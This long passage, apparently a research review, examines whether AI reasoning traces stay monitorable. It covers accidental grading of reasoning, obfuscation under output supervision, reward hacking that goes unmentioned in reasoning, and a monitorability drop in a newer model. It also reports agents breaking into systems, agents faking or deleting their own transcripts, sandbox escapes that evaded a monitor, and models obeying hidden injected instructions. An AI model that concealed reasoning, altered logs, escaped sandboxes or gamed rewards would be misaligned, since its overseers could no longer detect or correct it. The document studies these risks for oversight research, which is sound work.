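Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping such pressure off its models' reasoning, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had scanned earlier training runs with an automated system it built to detect training on the reasoning, and found that some graders had been given the reasoning along with the rest of the transcript. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models, OpenAI had used such a grader in 1.5% of episodes.

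OpenAI investigated whether this had done any damage and sent a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which published a review. The main evidence was that giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores they awarded, and that the models' monitorability, on Guan and colleagues' measure, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

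OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds. The amounts it tried did not change these features substantially. All but one of the experiments used more graded samples than any of the released models had received.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about releasing these models that the news alone would have caused. A very large effect would have shown up in the tests, and none did. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned to stop mentioning power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying.

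### Why a steady score is not enough

Redwood is still concerned that training could remove rare admissions that the model wants power without changing the monitorability score. In its hypothetical case, the model admits this in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalizes those episodes but otherwise ignores the reasoning.

This penalty applies in 0.1% of 1.5% of all episodes, which is 0.0015%, or 15 in a million. Redwood's review gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 150 in a million, which is ten times too high. That figure would be right if the penalty applied to 1% of the affected episodes, a case the review considers in a footnote.

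In a hypothetical training run of ten million episodes, the grader would read the reasoning in 150,000 and penalise the admission in 150. If the model made admissions equally often in the other episodes, another 9,850 would go unpunished. The 150 penalties could still matter, because the unpunished admissions earn no reward for honesty, so on average nothing pushes the model back towards making them. Whether they are enough depends on how far each one moves the model and whether what it learns on the affected tasks carries over to the rest.

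If the model did stop making the admission, a direct search might not reveal the change. Someone who read 1,000 chains of thought from the original model would expect to find one mention but would find none about 37% of the time, so finding none after training would be weak evidence of a change.

In this hypothetical case, Redwood thinks the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. But the developer would lose the early evidence that the model had a bad goal. The model might then act on that goal in small ways that need no written planning, and later models that learned from its outputs could inherit the problem.

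OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may well have read enough of the transcripts to know. The strength of the published case therefore depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood found the case very reasonable assuming the missing information supports OpenAI, and somewhat weaker if one ignores unsupported claims. Redwood called it "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of choosing what to reveal.

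### The question of dose

Nobody outside the companies can say how much grading of their reasoning these models received, because the percentages don't include the total amount of training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. For illustration, Redwood Research assumes a training run of ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of those tokens had an affected grader, and the reasoning changed the score in 1% of those cases, about 1.5 billion tokens would have come under pressure. If that second rate were 0.1%, as in the hypothetical case, the figure would be 150 million.

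Redwood thinks it plausible that even such a small fraction of a leading company's reinforcement learning involves more training than almost any published study of how quickly grading damages monitorability. The company's model is also more capable than the ones in those studies. A small experiment that found no harm is therefore limited reassurance for a company whose accident affected 1.5% of episodes.

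The dose also depends on how much the reasoning influences the score. OpenAI compared scores from graders with and without access to the reasoning. They matched about as often as scores from two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. But two differently worded prompts might produce different scores 3% of the time, in which case the comparison could not rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1% of scores. Redwood would have liked OpenAI to average over several prompts, measure how much access shifts the reward, and divide that shift by the standard deviation of rewards during training.

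Redwood assumes that weaker pressure on the reasoning has a proportionally weaker effect. If so, when the reasoning's influence on the reward is one ten-thousandth of the overall variation in rewards, a million episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 100 episodes in which the reasoning alone decides the reward. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but adds that the companies' training teams probably know much more.

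The assumption could fail under DeepSeek's algorithm, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose 16 attempts at a question all deserve full marks, but one loses a tenth of a point because of something in its reasoning. Its advantage is about −3.9, exactly as if it had lost the whole point, because the division cancels out the size of the deduction. When the attempts are otherwise tied, a small deduction for a sentence in the reasoning can therefore affect training as much as a large one. Usually the attempts also differ in other ways, which weakens the effect, and not every algorithm rescales rewards like this.

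The kind of statement the grader discourages also matters. A confident tone can appear in every episode, so training can act on it constantly. An admission that appears once in a thousand episodes is penalized far less often, but dropping it also requires a much smaller change in how the model writes. OpenAI's experiments provide little evidence about which factor matters more. Redwood has asked for versions that target rare statements about bad goals, which would be the most direct test.

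Finally, it would be a mistake to rank these incidents only by the percentage of episodes affected, because those episodes can be concentrated in one subject or one stage of training. The error that Anthropic first reported for Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, but all of them were requests for reports on misuse, so it could have affected a sizeable share of the training on that subject. It also occurred mostly near the end, when little training remained to undo it. Redwood Research thinks it could plausibly have influenced the model's behaviour.

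### Catching the error before training

The simplest check is to look at what the graders receive. Redwood suggests that someone at Anthropic could have inspected 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward calculation. The chance of catching the error this way depends on how common it is. The figures in the table are for an inspector who recognises every exposed chain of thought.

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
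|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.2% | 18% | About 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

Checking a hundred samples would almost certainly have revealed the error in Mythos Preview, if the inspector knew to look for it, but would probably have missed the exposure in Opus 4.6. Redwood suspects that such errors arise because many groups build training tasks in parallel, any of them can make the mistake, and nobody is responsible for checking all of their work. If so, inspecting a few examples from every type of task would be more efficient than sampling the whole run at random. Redwood also suggests extra checks on especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

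Another method needs no human reader, so a program can run it on thousands of episodes. A developer changes the reasoning in a completed episode, leaves the actions and answer as they were, and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than it does when the grader scores the same text twice, the reasoning is affecting the reward.

The choice of change matters, though. The grader in Redwood's hypothetical case reacts only to talk of seeking power, so rewording a chain of thought about spreadsheets would not change its score. To detect that grader, a developer would have to insert the kind of admission it might punish. It is safer to also check whether the grader receives the reasoning at all, since that does not require guessing what it would react to.

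OpenAI's automated scan is meant to catch exposure across whole training runs, and it has found mistakes that people had missed. Redwood hopes it will also prevent new ones. Redwood expects AI systems to focus on what their own training might have checked and to overlook such errors, so developers will probably need these tools more as they hand over more work to AI.

By Redwood's admittedly speculative estimate, someone could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and one person could have built, in a couple of weeks, a process that caught most faulty tasks before training. Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on reading the models' reasoning, and Redwood thinks this is why protecting it had not been a priority.

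## Does reasoning that is never graded stay informative?

Even if a developer closed every leak of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI found, it would still grade its models' answers during training. The same network writes the reasoning and the answers, so grading the answers can change the reasoning too. Larger models and new architectures can also make reasoning less informative, and rules about graders don't affect either.

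A developer who leaves a model's reasoning ungraded is protecting a record that was already partial. In its 2025 study of faithfulness, Anthropic put hints in questions and checked whether reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it. This was a hard test, because a model can use a hint without writing anything about it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint less than half the time.

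### How grading an answer changes the reasoning before it

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) tested OpenAI's advice to train only against monitors that cannot see the reasoning. The reasoning still came to conceal bad behaviour, and the paper gives two causes.

One is habit. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to make everything it writes look safe.

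The other cause is that the model's reasoning is an input to its answer, so harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely. Such answers earn higher rewards, and training then reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning.

Suppose a model sometimes uses a leaked solution, and a grader gives each attempt one point unless the final answer mentions the leak, in which case it gives zero. The model discusses the leak in half of its chains of thought. When it does, the answer mentions the leak 80% of the time, and when it doesn't, only 20% of the time. Attempts that discuss the leak in their reasoning therefore earn 0.2 on average, and the others earn 0.8. Because 0.2 is below the overall average of 0.5, training makes reasoning that discusses the leak less likely, even though the grader never reads the reasoning.

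The paper proposes a remedy for each cause. "Reward targeting" applies the penalty for a bad answer only to the text of the answer. In the example, the model would still learn to leave the leak out of its answer, but the penalty would no longer directly affect the reasoning. "Mind and face" training has one model write the reasoning and another write the answer, so what the second model learns about looking good can't spread to the reasoning through shared weights.

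Compared with ordinary training, the remedies improved monitorability or task performance without worsening the other (a Pareto improvement). But using two models takes more memory, and reward targeting gives up some useful training, because a penalty that isn't applied to the reasoning cannot teach the model to plan better.

### Unfamiliar tasks

An experiment in May 2026 suggests that grading a model's answers may affect its reasoning even on tasks outside training. If so, a developer might not be able to trust the reasoning on a subject just by keeping that subject free of such grading.

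The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as the score a grader would give an option or the user's own opinion. The instructions were to ignore the leak, but the reward favoured answers that used it. Another model deducted points when the text revealed that the leak had been used. In some runs it checked the reasoning, and in others only a summary written afterwards for the user.

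In each run, the researchers trained the model on three of the four kinds of question, mixed with 800 ordinary questions, and tested it on the fourth. They also tested it on medical questions in which a user stated a false and dangerous belief.

When the penalty fell on the reasoning, the models used the leaks almost every time on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of these cases. Both patterns carried over to the unfamiliar questions, including the medical ones. More surprisingly, the same thing happened when the penalty fell only on the summary. A developer could therefore never grade the reasoning and still have a monitor that misses this behavior, even on a subject that was not graded in training.

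The experiment shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often. It used one family of small models, and the published charts show the clearest of four runs. The effect was weaker when the researchers rewrote the questions so that the leak appeared in ordinary prose instead of between special markers. In that version, when they penalised Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the effect spread clearly to only two of the four kinds of question. The penalty on summaries was also stricter than the penalty on reasoning, so the results can't show which would be riskier to penalise at the same strength.

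A larger limitation is that a model can pick the leaked option without reasoning about it. Korbak and colleagues expect reasoning to be most reliable when a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed, and these tasks didn't test that. They resemble quick misconduct, such as agreeing with a mistaken user, more than a long plan to sabotage a project.

### Rewards that favour the wrong thing

A model's stated reasoning can leave out an admission even if training never penalises admissions. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the grader read only the output and never penalised the model for revealing anything, but it rewarded the wrong behaviour.

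The researchers trained three open models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a flawed one. In the simplest task, the prompt set a word limit, and the flawed reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally, and under the flawed reward it earned more for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model wrote programs and earned the flawed reward only if they passed some tests and failed others.

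Models trained on the correct reward did these things in 5% of attempts on average, while models trained on the flawed reward did them in 87%. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. When the monitor had to identify which reward a model was trained on, it averaged 0.17 on a measure similar to Guan and colleagues', on which random guessing scores 0.25. It did worse than guessing because it rarely flagged anything.

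Training changed what the models did, but they mostly kept reasoning about the task as the prompt described it. They were not necessarily trying to conceal anything. The reward is not in the prompt, so a model can learn to satisfy it without having a reason to mention it.

OpenAI's coding experiment also had flawed tests and, at first, no penalty on the reasoning, yet that model often wrote out its plans to cheat. One likely reason for the difference is that a model has to work out how to subvert the tests in a code repository, but it can exceed a word limit without any planning. The rewards in the newer study were also unusual because they contradicted the instructions on every question. A real grader is more likely to be right most of the time and exploitable occasionally.

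The researchers found a remedy that doesn't require grading the reasoning. They collected attempts that had earned different rewards and asked a language model to describe what the reward seemed to favour. They added that description to the prompt during training, and the models began to discuss the reward in their reasoning. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. A developer with an accurate description of the flaw might do better to fix the grader, but that isn't always practical, and the description at least shows where to look.

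### When training makes reasoning more informative

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. They mostly tested monitorability by planting hints, much as Anthropic had done, and checking whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint had changed the answer. The table shows the two models' average change in monitorability on a scale from 0 to 1.

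| Training tasks | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All kinds together | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, though the early figures are somewhat too high because they use the best result from the first 300 steps, which will partly reflect luck. The choice of tasks also made a large difference. Training on science made Qwen3-4B's reasoning less informative on programming questions, while a final round of training on following instructions raised the larger model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller one's from 0.42 to 0.57.

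This is useful to a developer who wants more informative reasoning without grading it, since developers can choose the training tasks. But the improvement may be narrower than it looks. Xiong and colleagues attribute it mainly to more uniform responses and closer attention to the prompt, and they found no sign that the answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. A model that pays closer attention to the prompt will probably mention a hint in it, but wouldn't necessarily become more likely to write about a motive that isn't in the prompt. Better performance on the tasks also didn't reliably make a model easier to monitor.

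Larger models showed a similar pattern. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that monitorability rose at first and then changed little in two of its large reinforcement learning runs. It warned that two runs were not much evidence and that much longer training could still reduce monitorability. For instance, length limits encourage a model to write less, and a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to lead to low-scoring answers.

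### Control over the reasoning

To mislead a monitor, a model would need to control what it wrote in its reasoning while still solving the task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. Controllability is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

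Of the 13 models in the study, the best followed the instruction 15.4% of the time and the worst 0.1%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Telling them someone was monitoring them made only a slight difference.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their stated reasoning, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one open model with seven billion parameters, this control fell more than tenfold during training. That was encouraging because developers were planning more reinforcement learning anyway. It suggested that the training that made models more capable might also keep their reasoning candid.

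OpenAI said it did not know why models had so little control over their reasoning, or whether that would last. Control was not low in every company's models. Cheng (2026) writes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody noticed when it came out because the test did not exist yet.

A high controllability score is worth knowing about, but it doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is misleading. A model that can write its reasoning in lowercase on request may have no tendency to leave anything out of it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depended on the instruction the models were given and the behaviour the monitor was looking for.

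### Better prediction and looped models

In November 2026, OpenAI published a broader study of what makes reasoning harder to monitor. It looked at controllability and at how much a model can do without writing any reasoning. Either ability could undermine monitorability, which the study did not measure directly.

The second ability grows as a model gets better at predicting text, which researchers measure by perplexity:

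perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

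draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link and wants every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models. This cause is hard to avoid. A developer could stop lowering perplexity only by giving up one of the main ways of making models better.

Developers have more choice over architecture. A looped Transformer passes information through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, while an ordinary one does so only once. Using 50 layers four times allows about as many successive steps as using 200 layers once, and none of those steps produces text that a monitor could read.

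Astra reportedly uses this design. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about its effect on Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read any of the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead an effort to set an industry-wide standard.

A developer can't judge how looping affects monitorability just by checking whether the reasoning has become shorter. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested the Ouro models on eight tasks with different numbers of loops. Going from four loops to eight left reasoning length about the same on most tasks, and changes in length did not reliably predict changes in monitorability.

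OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, the opposite of the trend it had reported in March. It expects smarter models to be harder to monitor, but it based that forecast on two abilities it called imperfect proxies. By then, there was already direct evidence from Astra.

### The drop in Astra

Astra's system card reports a large change between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, Astra. The table's first row gives OpenAI's results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, a range used because longer reasoning is harder to control. The other two rows come from UK AISI tests described in the card.

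| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (OpenAI's test) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (UK AISI's test) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem it could solve half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first-row figure for GPT-5.5 Thinking, the model before Sol, was 1.7%. The last row measures problems by how long they would take a person. UK AISI warned that Astra's result in that row might be inflated, because the model may have seen some of the problems during training. Half of Astra's figure would still be more than four times Sol's.

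These results measure what Astra can do. OpenAI also used the evaluations of Guan and colleagues to test what a monitor could learn from Astra's reasoning when nobody had asked it to hide anything. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing at all, and often left out what the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when the two models wrote equally long chains of thought, and on several tests it largely closed at the longer lengths.

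It remained on two tests. One concerned destructive actions. In the other, Astra answered health questions after reading a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted its answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. As with the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment, the influence can be detected only by comparing many decisions made with and without it.

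However, monitors that saw only Astra's actions and answers did better than they had with Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But some of the improvement came from quirks of the tests, and monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. Even when OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model apparently could not do so on tasks it could complete only by reasoning in writing.

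The cause of the change is still unclear, and OpenAI was still investigating it when it published the card. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant grading of the reasoning took place, and quite confident that changes to the architecture do not explain the rise in controllability. Unlike in earlier models, controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, and it rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning. Greater capability could explain both increases, but so could some other common cause.

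Outsiders can't check these statements about Astra's training, and OpenAI has overlooked accidental grading before. Even if there was "no significant direct grading", a grader that read only the answers could have affected the reasoning by the routes described above.

This problem extends beyond one company. In May 2026, UK AISI published a forecast of how oversight of AI systems was likely to weaken. The decline that Taylor and colleagues reported in December appeared in the institute's pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the results as a problem both for overseeing models in use and for investigating incidents afterwards. An investigator who finds an almost empty chain of thought has to reconstruct the model's motive from its actions.

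AISI also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. Its reasoning was still generally understandable. But reasoning is less useful to a monitor that has to guess what the shorthand means, even if all the relevant information is there.

### Does the ban still matter?

Astra makes it hard to believe that keeping graders away from the reasoning is enough. If OpenAI's account of the training is accurate, the company closely followed its rule against grading the reasoning, and the reasoning still became substantially less informative. One could reasonably conclude that the rule gets too much attention, and that developers should worry more about perplexity, architecture, flawed rewards and the examples that models imitate. Redwood Research's caution against focusing too heavily on accidental grading supports this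 view.

The obvious reply is that grading the reasoning is still harmful and is much easier to avoid than most of the other causes. A developer can hide the reasoning from a grader without making the model worse at predicting text. The best direct comparison comes from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes. Google examined a small training run, separate from any released model, in which training had acted on the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

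Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same run, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, a model that began with 100 hacks, 11 of them silent, would have ended with 126, about 46 of them silent. In a comparable run where graders could not see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so hiding the reasoning seems to have prevented the decline. This is only one small experiment with a short public account, but it compares training with and without graders seeing the reasoning, which the studies of Astra can't do.

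Leaving reasoning ungraded also makes other problems easier to diagnose. When Astra's reasoning became less informative, OpenAI could treat direct grading as an unlikely cause and look for others, which Anthropic could not do for Mythos Preview.

How much a ban protects depends on the task. If a model can cheat without writing anything down, its reasoning would reveal little, however carefully the developer had protected it from training pressure. On such tasks, a developer gains more from checking the model's actions and risks less by trying a method such as Anwar and Bakker's, which trains the model to write more informative reasoning. OpenAI is now looking into training that would make reasoning easier to monitor without encouraging obfuscation. It says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit, which it has not published, unless it finds new ways to show that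 its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

On harder tasks, the model's reasoning is still useful enough to monitors to be worth protecting. Monitors that read Astra's reasoning did substantially better in OpenAI's ordinary tests than monitors that saw only its actions, and its longer chains of thought were nearly as informative as Sol's on most tests. A developer can get more of this longer reasoning by accepting the monitorability tax and letting the model think for longer. In its earlier tests, OpenAI also got more information from short reasoning by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". The improvement was larger when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the question than when it saw only the reply. That advantage would probably shrink if graders had taught the model to be careful about what it wrote in that reasoning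 too.

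## Where giving reasons in law resembles model training and where it does not

Legal writers on AI mostly want a model's reasoning as evidence of what an AI agent was doing when it caused harm, a purpose that judges' opinions rarely serve. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable by making it harder to scrutinise. They start from incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

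An earlier article, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why accountability might depend on the reasoning. It argues that the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves. Many legal duties depend on a mental state, such as knowledge or intent. Courts can't observe people's mental states, so they infer them from what people did and said. The article compares a chain of thought to a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why. If an agent wrote that its action would have a certain result, that is good evidence that it "knew", which may support a finding of intent. But the article warns that a chain of thought without guilty thoughts is only weak evidence of innocence. Penalizing incriminating reasoning in training would therefore remove the sentences a court could use, and those left would prove little.

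Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recounts that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own reasoning. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they mistakenly believed there was a scorer that would read them. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations. These were all small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

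*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) makes accountability depend less on the model's stated reasoning. It argues that courts infer, impute and sometimes invent intent to allocate blame and risk, so legal intent was never simply a report of what went on in someone's mind. It also argues that existing doctrines can already attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people or companies behind it. On this view, a company could be liable for its agent even if the agent's reasoning were blank. That might settle who pays, but a regulator still wouldn't know what went wrong or whether the next model is likely to do the same.

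### Opinion, draft or private notes

The legal evidence supports different advice depending on which legal text a chain of thought resembles. The comparison in the table is an inference from separate work on courts and on models, not the result of a study.

| | Published opinion | Draft opinion | Judge's private notes | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the author writes it | Usually after the vote | Before the result is final | While still deciding | Before the answer |
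| Who reads it | The parties, other courts, the public | Colleagues and clerks | Normally only the judge | Monitors, developers, sometimes users |
| Whether the decision depends on it | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes on hard tasks, often not on easy ones |
| What a critic can do | Appeal, or attack it in print | Persuade the judge to change it | Nothing | Change the model, if the criticism becomes a reward |

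Appeals courts routinely assess published opinions, so grading a chain of thought would be unremarkable if it were like one. An opinion exists to justify a decision. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of GPT-5.4 on human rights cases, ranks sound legal reasoning above correctly predicting the court's decision, because reasoning makes courts legitimate in a democracy. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) takes a similar view of legitimacy and focuses on which official acts give an answer legal force, rather than on how a system produced it.

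A judicial opinion can be adequate even if the judge followed a hunch and found a good legal argument afterward. But monitoring a model through its stated reasoning only works if that reasoning shows how the model actually reached its decision. If the model decides to cheat and then describes a respectable plan, the monitor can't detect the cheating from that description.

Models are already good at writing this sort of text. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a GPT model the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges, and asked for a one-paragraph rationale. The model mentioned precedent in 99% of its rationales, compared with 61% of the judges'. It never mentioned policy, which 16% of the judges did. None of its rationales contradicted its decision, while about a tenth of the judges' did. A grader would probably prefer the model's paragraphs, but neat reasons are weak evidence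 of what produced a decision. In the original experiment, the judges' reasons showed almost no sign of how much the defendant had affected their decisions.

On a hard problem, a chain of thought is more like a draft. Later steps build on earlier ones and the result can still change, as when a judge finds that an opinion "won't write". Judges show drafts to colleagues, whose objections sometimes change the outcome, so this analogy favours some kinds of feedback on the reasoning. Grading the steps of a proof is like a colleague pointing out a gap in the argument, which may improve the decision. Penalising every mention of cheating is closer to a colleague warning that a paragraph will look bad, which mostly improves the wording.

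People who oppose grading a model's reasoning treat it like a judge's private notes, but the government's internal papers in the census case are a closer match because a court did read them. The law stops others from reading a judge's notes, whereas opponents of grading want monitors to read all of the reasoning and object only to rewarding or penalizing it.

Papers like that become less useful once their writers expect a court to see them. The agents at OpenAI looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they wrongly believed there was a scorer. Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning may therefore not be enough if the model has learned from the rest of its training to expect a grader.

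No single one of these legal texts matches a chain of thought on every task. A chain of thought can be like a draft when the model needs it and like notes when it doesn't, and grading it for appearance makes it more like an opinion. A developer who wants to apply the legal evidence has to determine what purpose the chain of thought serves on the particular task.

### Incentives and selection

Pressure works differently on officials and models, even where their stated reasons match. No study has put both under the same pressure, so whether each difference makes training safer or riskier is also an inference.

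New York's police officers changed their conduct on the day of the new order, before any supervisor could have punished them under it, because they anticipated what a supervisor would object to. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, mainly adjusts a model's behavior based on what it has already tried.

Training also involves far more attempts. A judge who wrote 100 opinions a year for 30 years would write 3,000. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 attempts in each of 10,400 rounds, or about 5.3 million in all. If a way of hiding misconduct turned up by chance once in 100,000 attempts, it would have about a 3% chance of appearing in the judge's career, but the training run would produce about 53 examples even if the trick never became more common. If those examples received more reward than average, it would become more common. Judges don't write at random and can invent an evasion on purpose,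 but training can find one without any such purpose. In the worked example of a fine on stated cheats, training ends up favouring unstated ones.

This makes pressure on the reasoning riskier than the legal evidence suggests, at least when the grader has little other evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. With good independent evidence, the number of attempts could become an advantage. Appeals courts review only some decisions, whereas a grader can check the actions in every training episode, so it could favor honest work more consistently than any system for reviewing officials does.

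### Steps the model cannot skip

A judge can decide a case before writing the opinion, or ask a clerk to write it, but a model working on a long problem can't leave the writing until later because it uses the text as working memory. If a harmful plan needs many written steps, a model that stops writing them openly can't carry out the plan unless it finds a disguise that still lets it keep track of them. Finding such a disguise is harder than giving a more acceptable reason for a decision already made, so training pressure is less likely to produce concealment on these tasks than the legal evidence suggests.

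The tests by Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI give this some support. Even recent models struggle to keep specified content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

In another of these tests, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This fits the idea that elaborate misconduct is harder to hide, though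 it isn't direct evidence about written reasoning.

The protection is shrinking, however, as models like Astra do more without written steps. When a model can do a task without writing, its chain of thought may only explain a choice it has already made, even though the text comes before the answer. The discouraging findings about reasons people write after deciding then become more relevant.

Stated reasoning is most useful to monitors on the tasks where training pressure seems least likely to cause concealment. A developer who misjudged the risk on these tasks would lose more than on an easy task.

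### Careers and colleagues

Officials who must give reasons usually have other motives for behaving well. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* lists several that an AI agent would lack by default if its developer had trained it only to do what its user intends. They include personal morality and fear of prison, reputational damage, lawsuits, or congressional oversight. The *Proceedings* discusses designing agents to follow the law as a remedy.

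In court, other pressures work alongside the duty to give reasons. Prosecutors who invent an excuse for removing a juror may have to face the same judge next month, and many would be ashamed to lie. Liu's experiments with Chinese judges can't separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of years spent trying to apply the law. Results from judges therefore probably overstate how much the same demand would help a model, which makes pressure on its reasoning riskier.

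Career concerns can also make people less frank. Newer members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee asked fewer questions once they knew that the public would read the transcripts. A model has no career to protect, so if training hasn't taught it to expect a grader, its reasoning might be franker than anything an official would write down. This possibility favours leaving the reasoning alone, and studies of officials could easily miss it.

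Some legal writers would instead try to give models part of a lawyer's training. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes training them on selected examples of legal reasoning and on the principles courts use to interpret texts. It also proposes testing whether models really use these methods on ambiguous rules, including the instructions in their own prompts. These tests seem essential, because a model could learn to write like a lawyer without learning to base its decisions on the law.

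### Running the decision again

A developer can run the same model on the same case many times, changing one thing to see whether it affects the decision. Spamann and Klöhn couldn't do this with federal judges, because a judge can't decide an appeal, forget it and decide it again with a different general as the defendant. They had to compare two groups of judges to find out whether the choice of defendant had influenced them. A court reviewing a single opinion can't rerun the decision either.

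*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested seven open models on legal questions. When told to justify a verdict by naming the statute or precedent behind it, the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of their responses. The researchers then changed the authority and checked whether the verdict changed too. On questions about American case law, the verdict changed at most 22% of the time. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the U.S. Supreme Court, it changed 30% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

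A different authority won't always call for a different verdict, so the ideal rate of changed verdicts is below 100%. But five of the models also followed an improper instruction 73% to 96% of the time when it was hidden in the facts of the case. The instruction influenced them more reliably than the law they cited, and a reader could not have detected this from the citations alone.

Developers can alter a model's reasoning as well as the question. When OpenAI and Apollo Research removed remarks about being evaluated from their models' reasoning, covert actions increased. Anwar and Bakker's reward depends on a similar comparison, since it scores each output against the reasoning from other attempts, and nobody could train judges that way.

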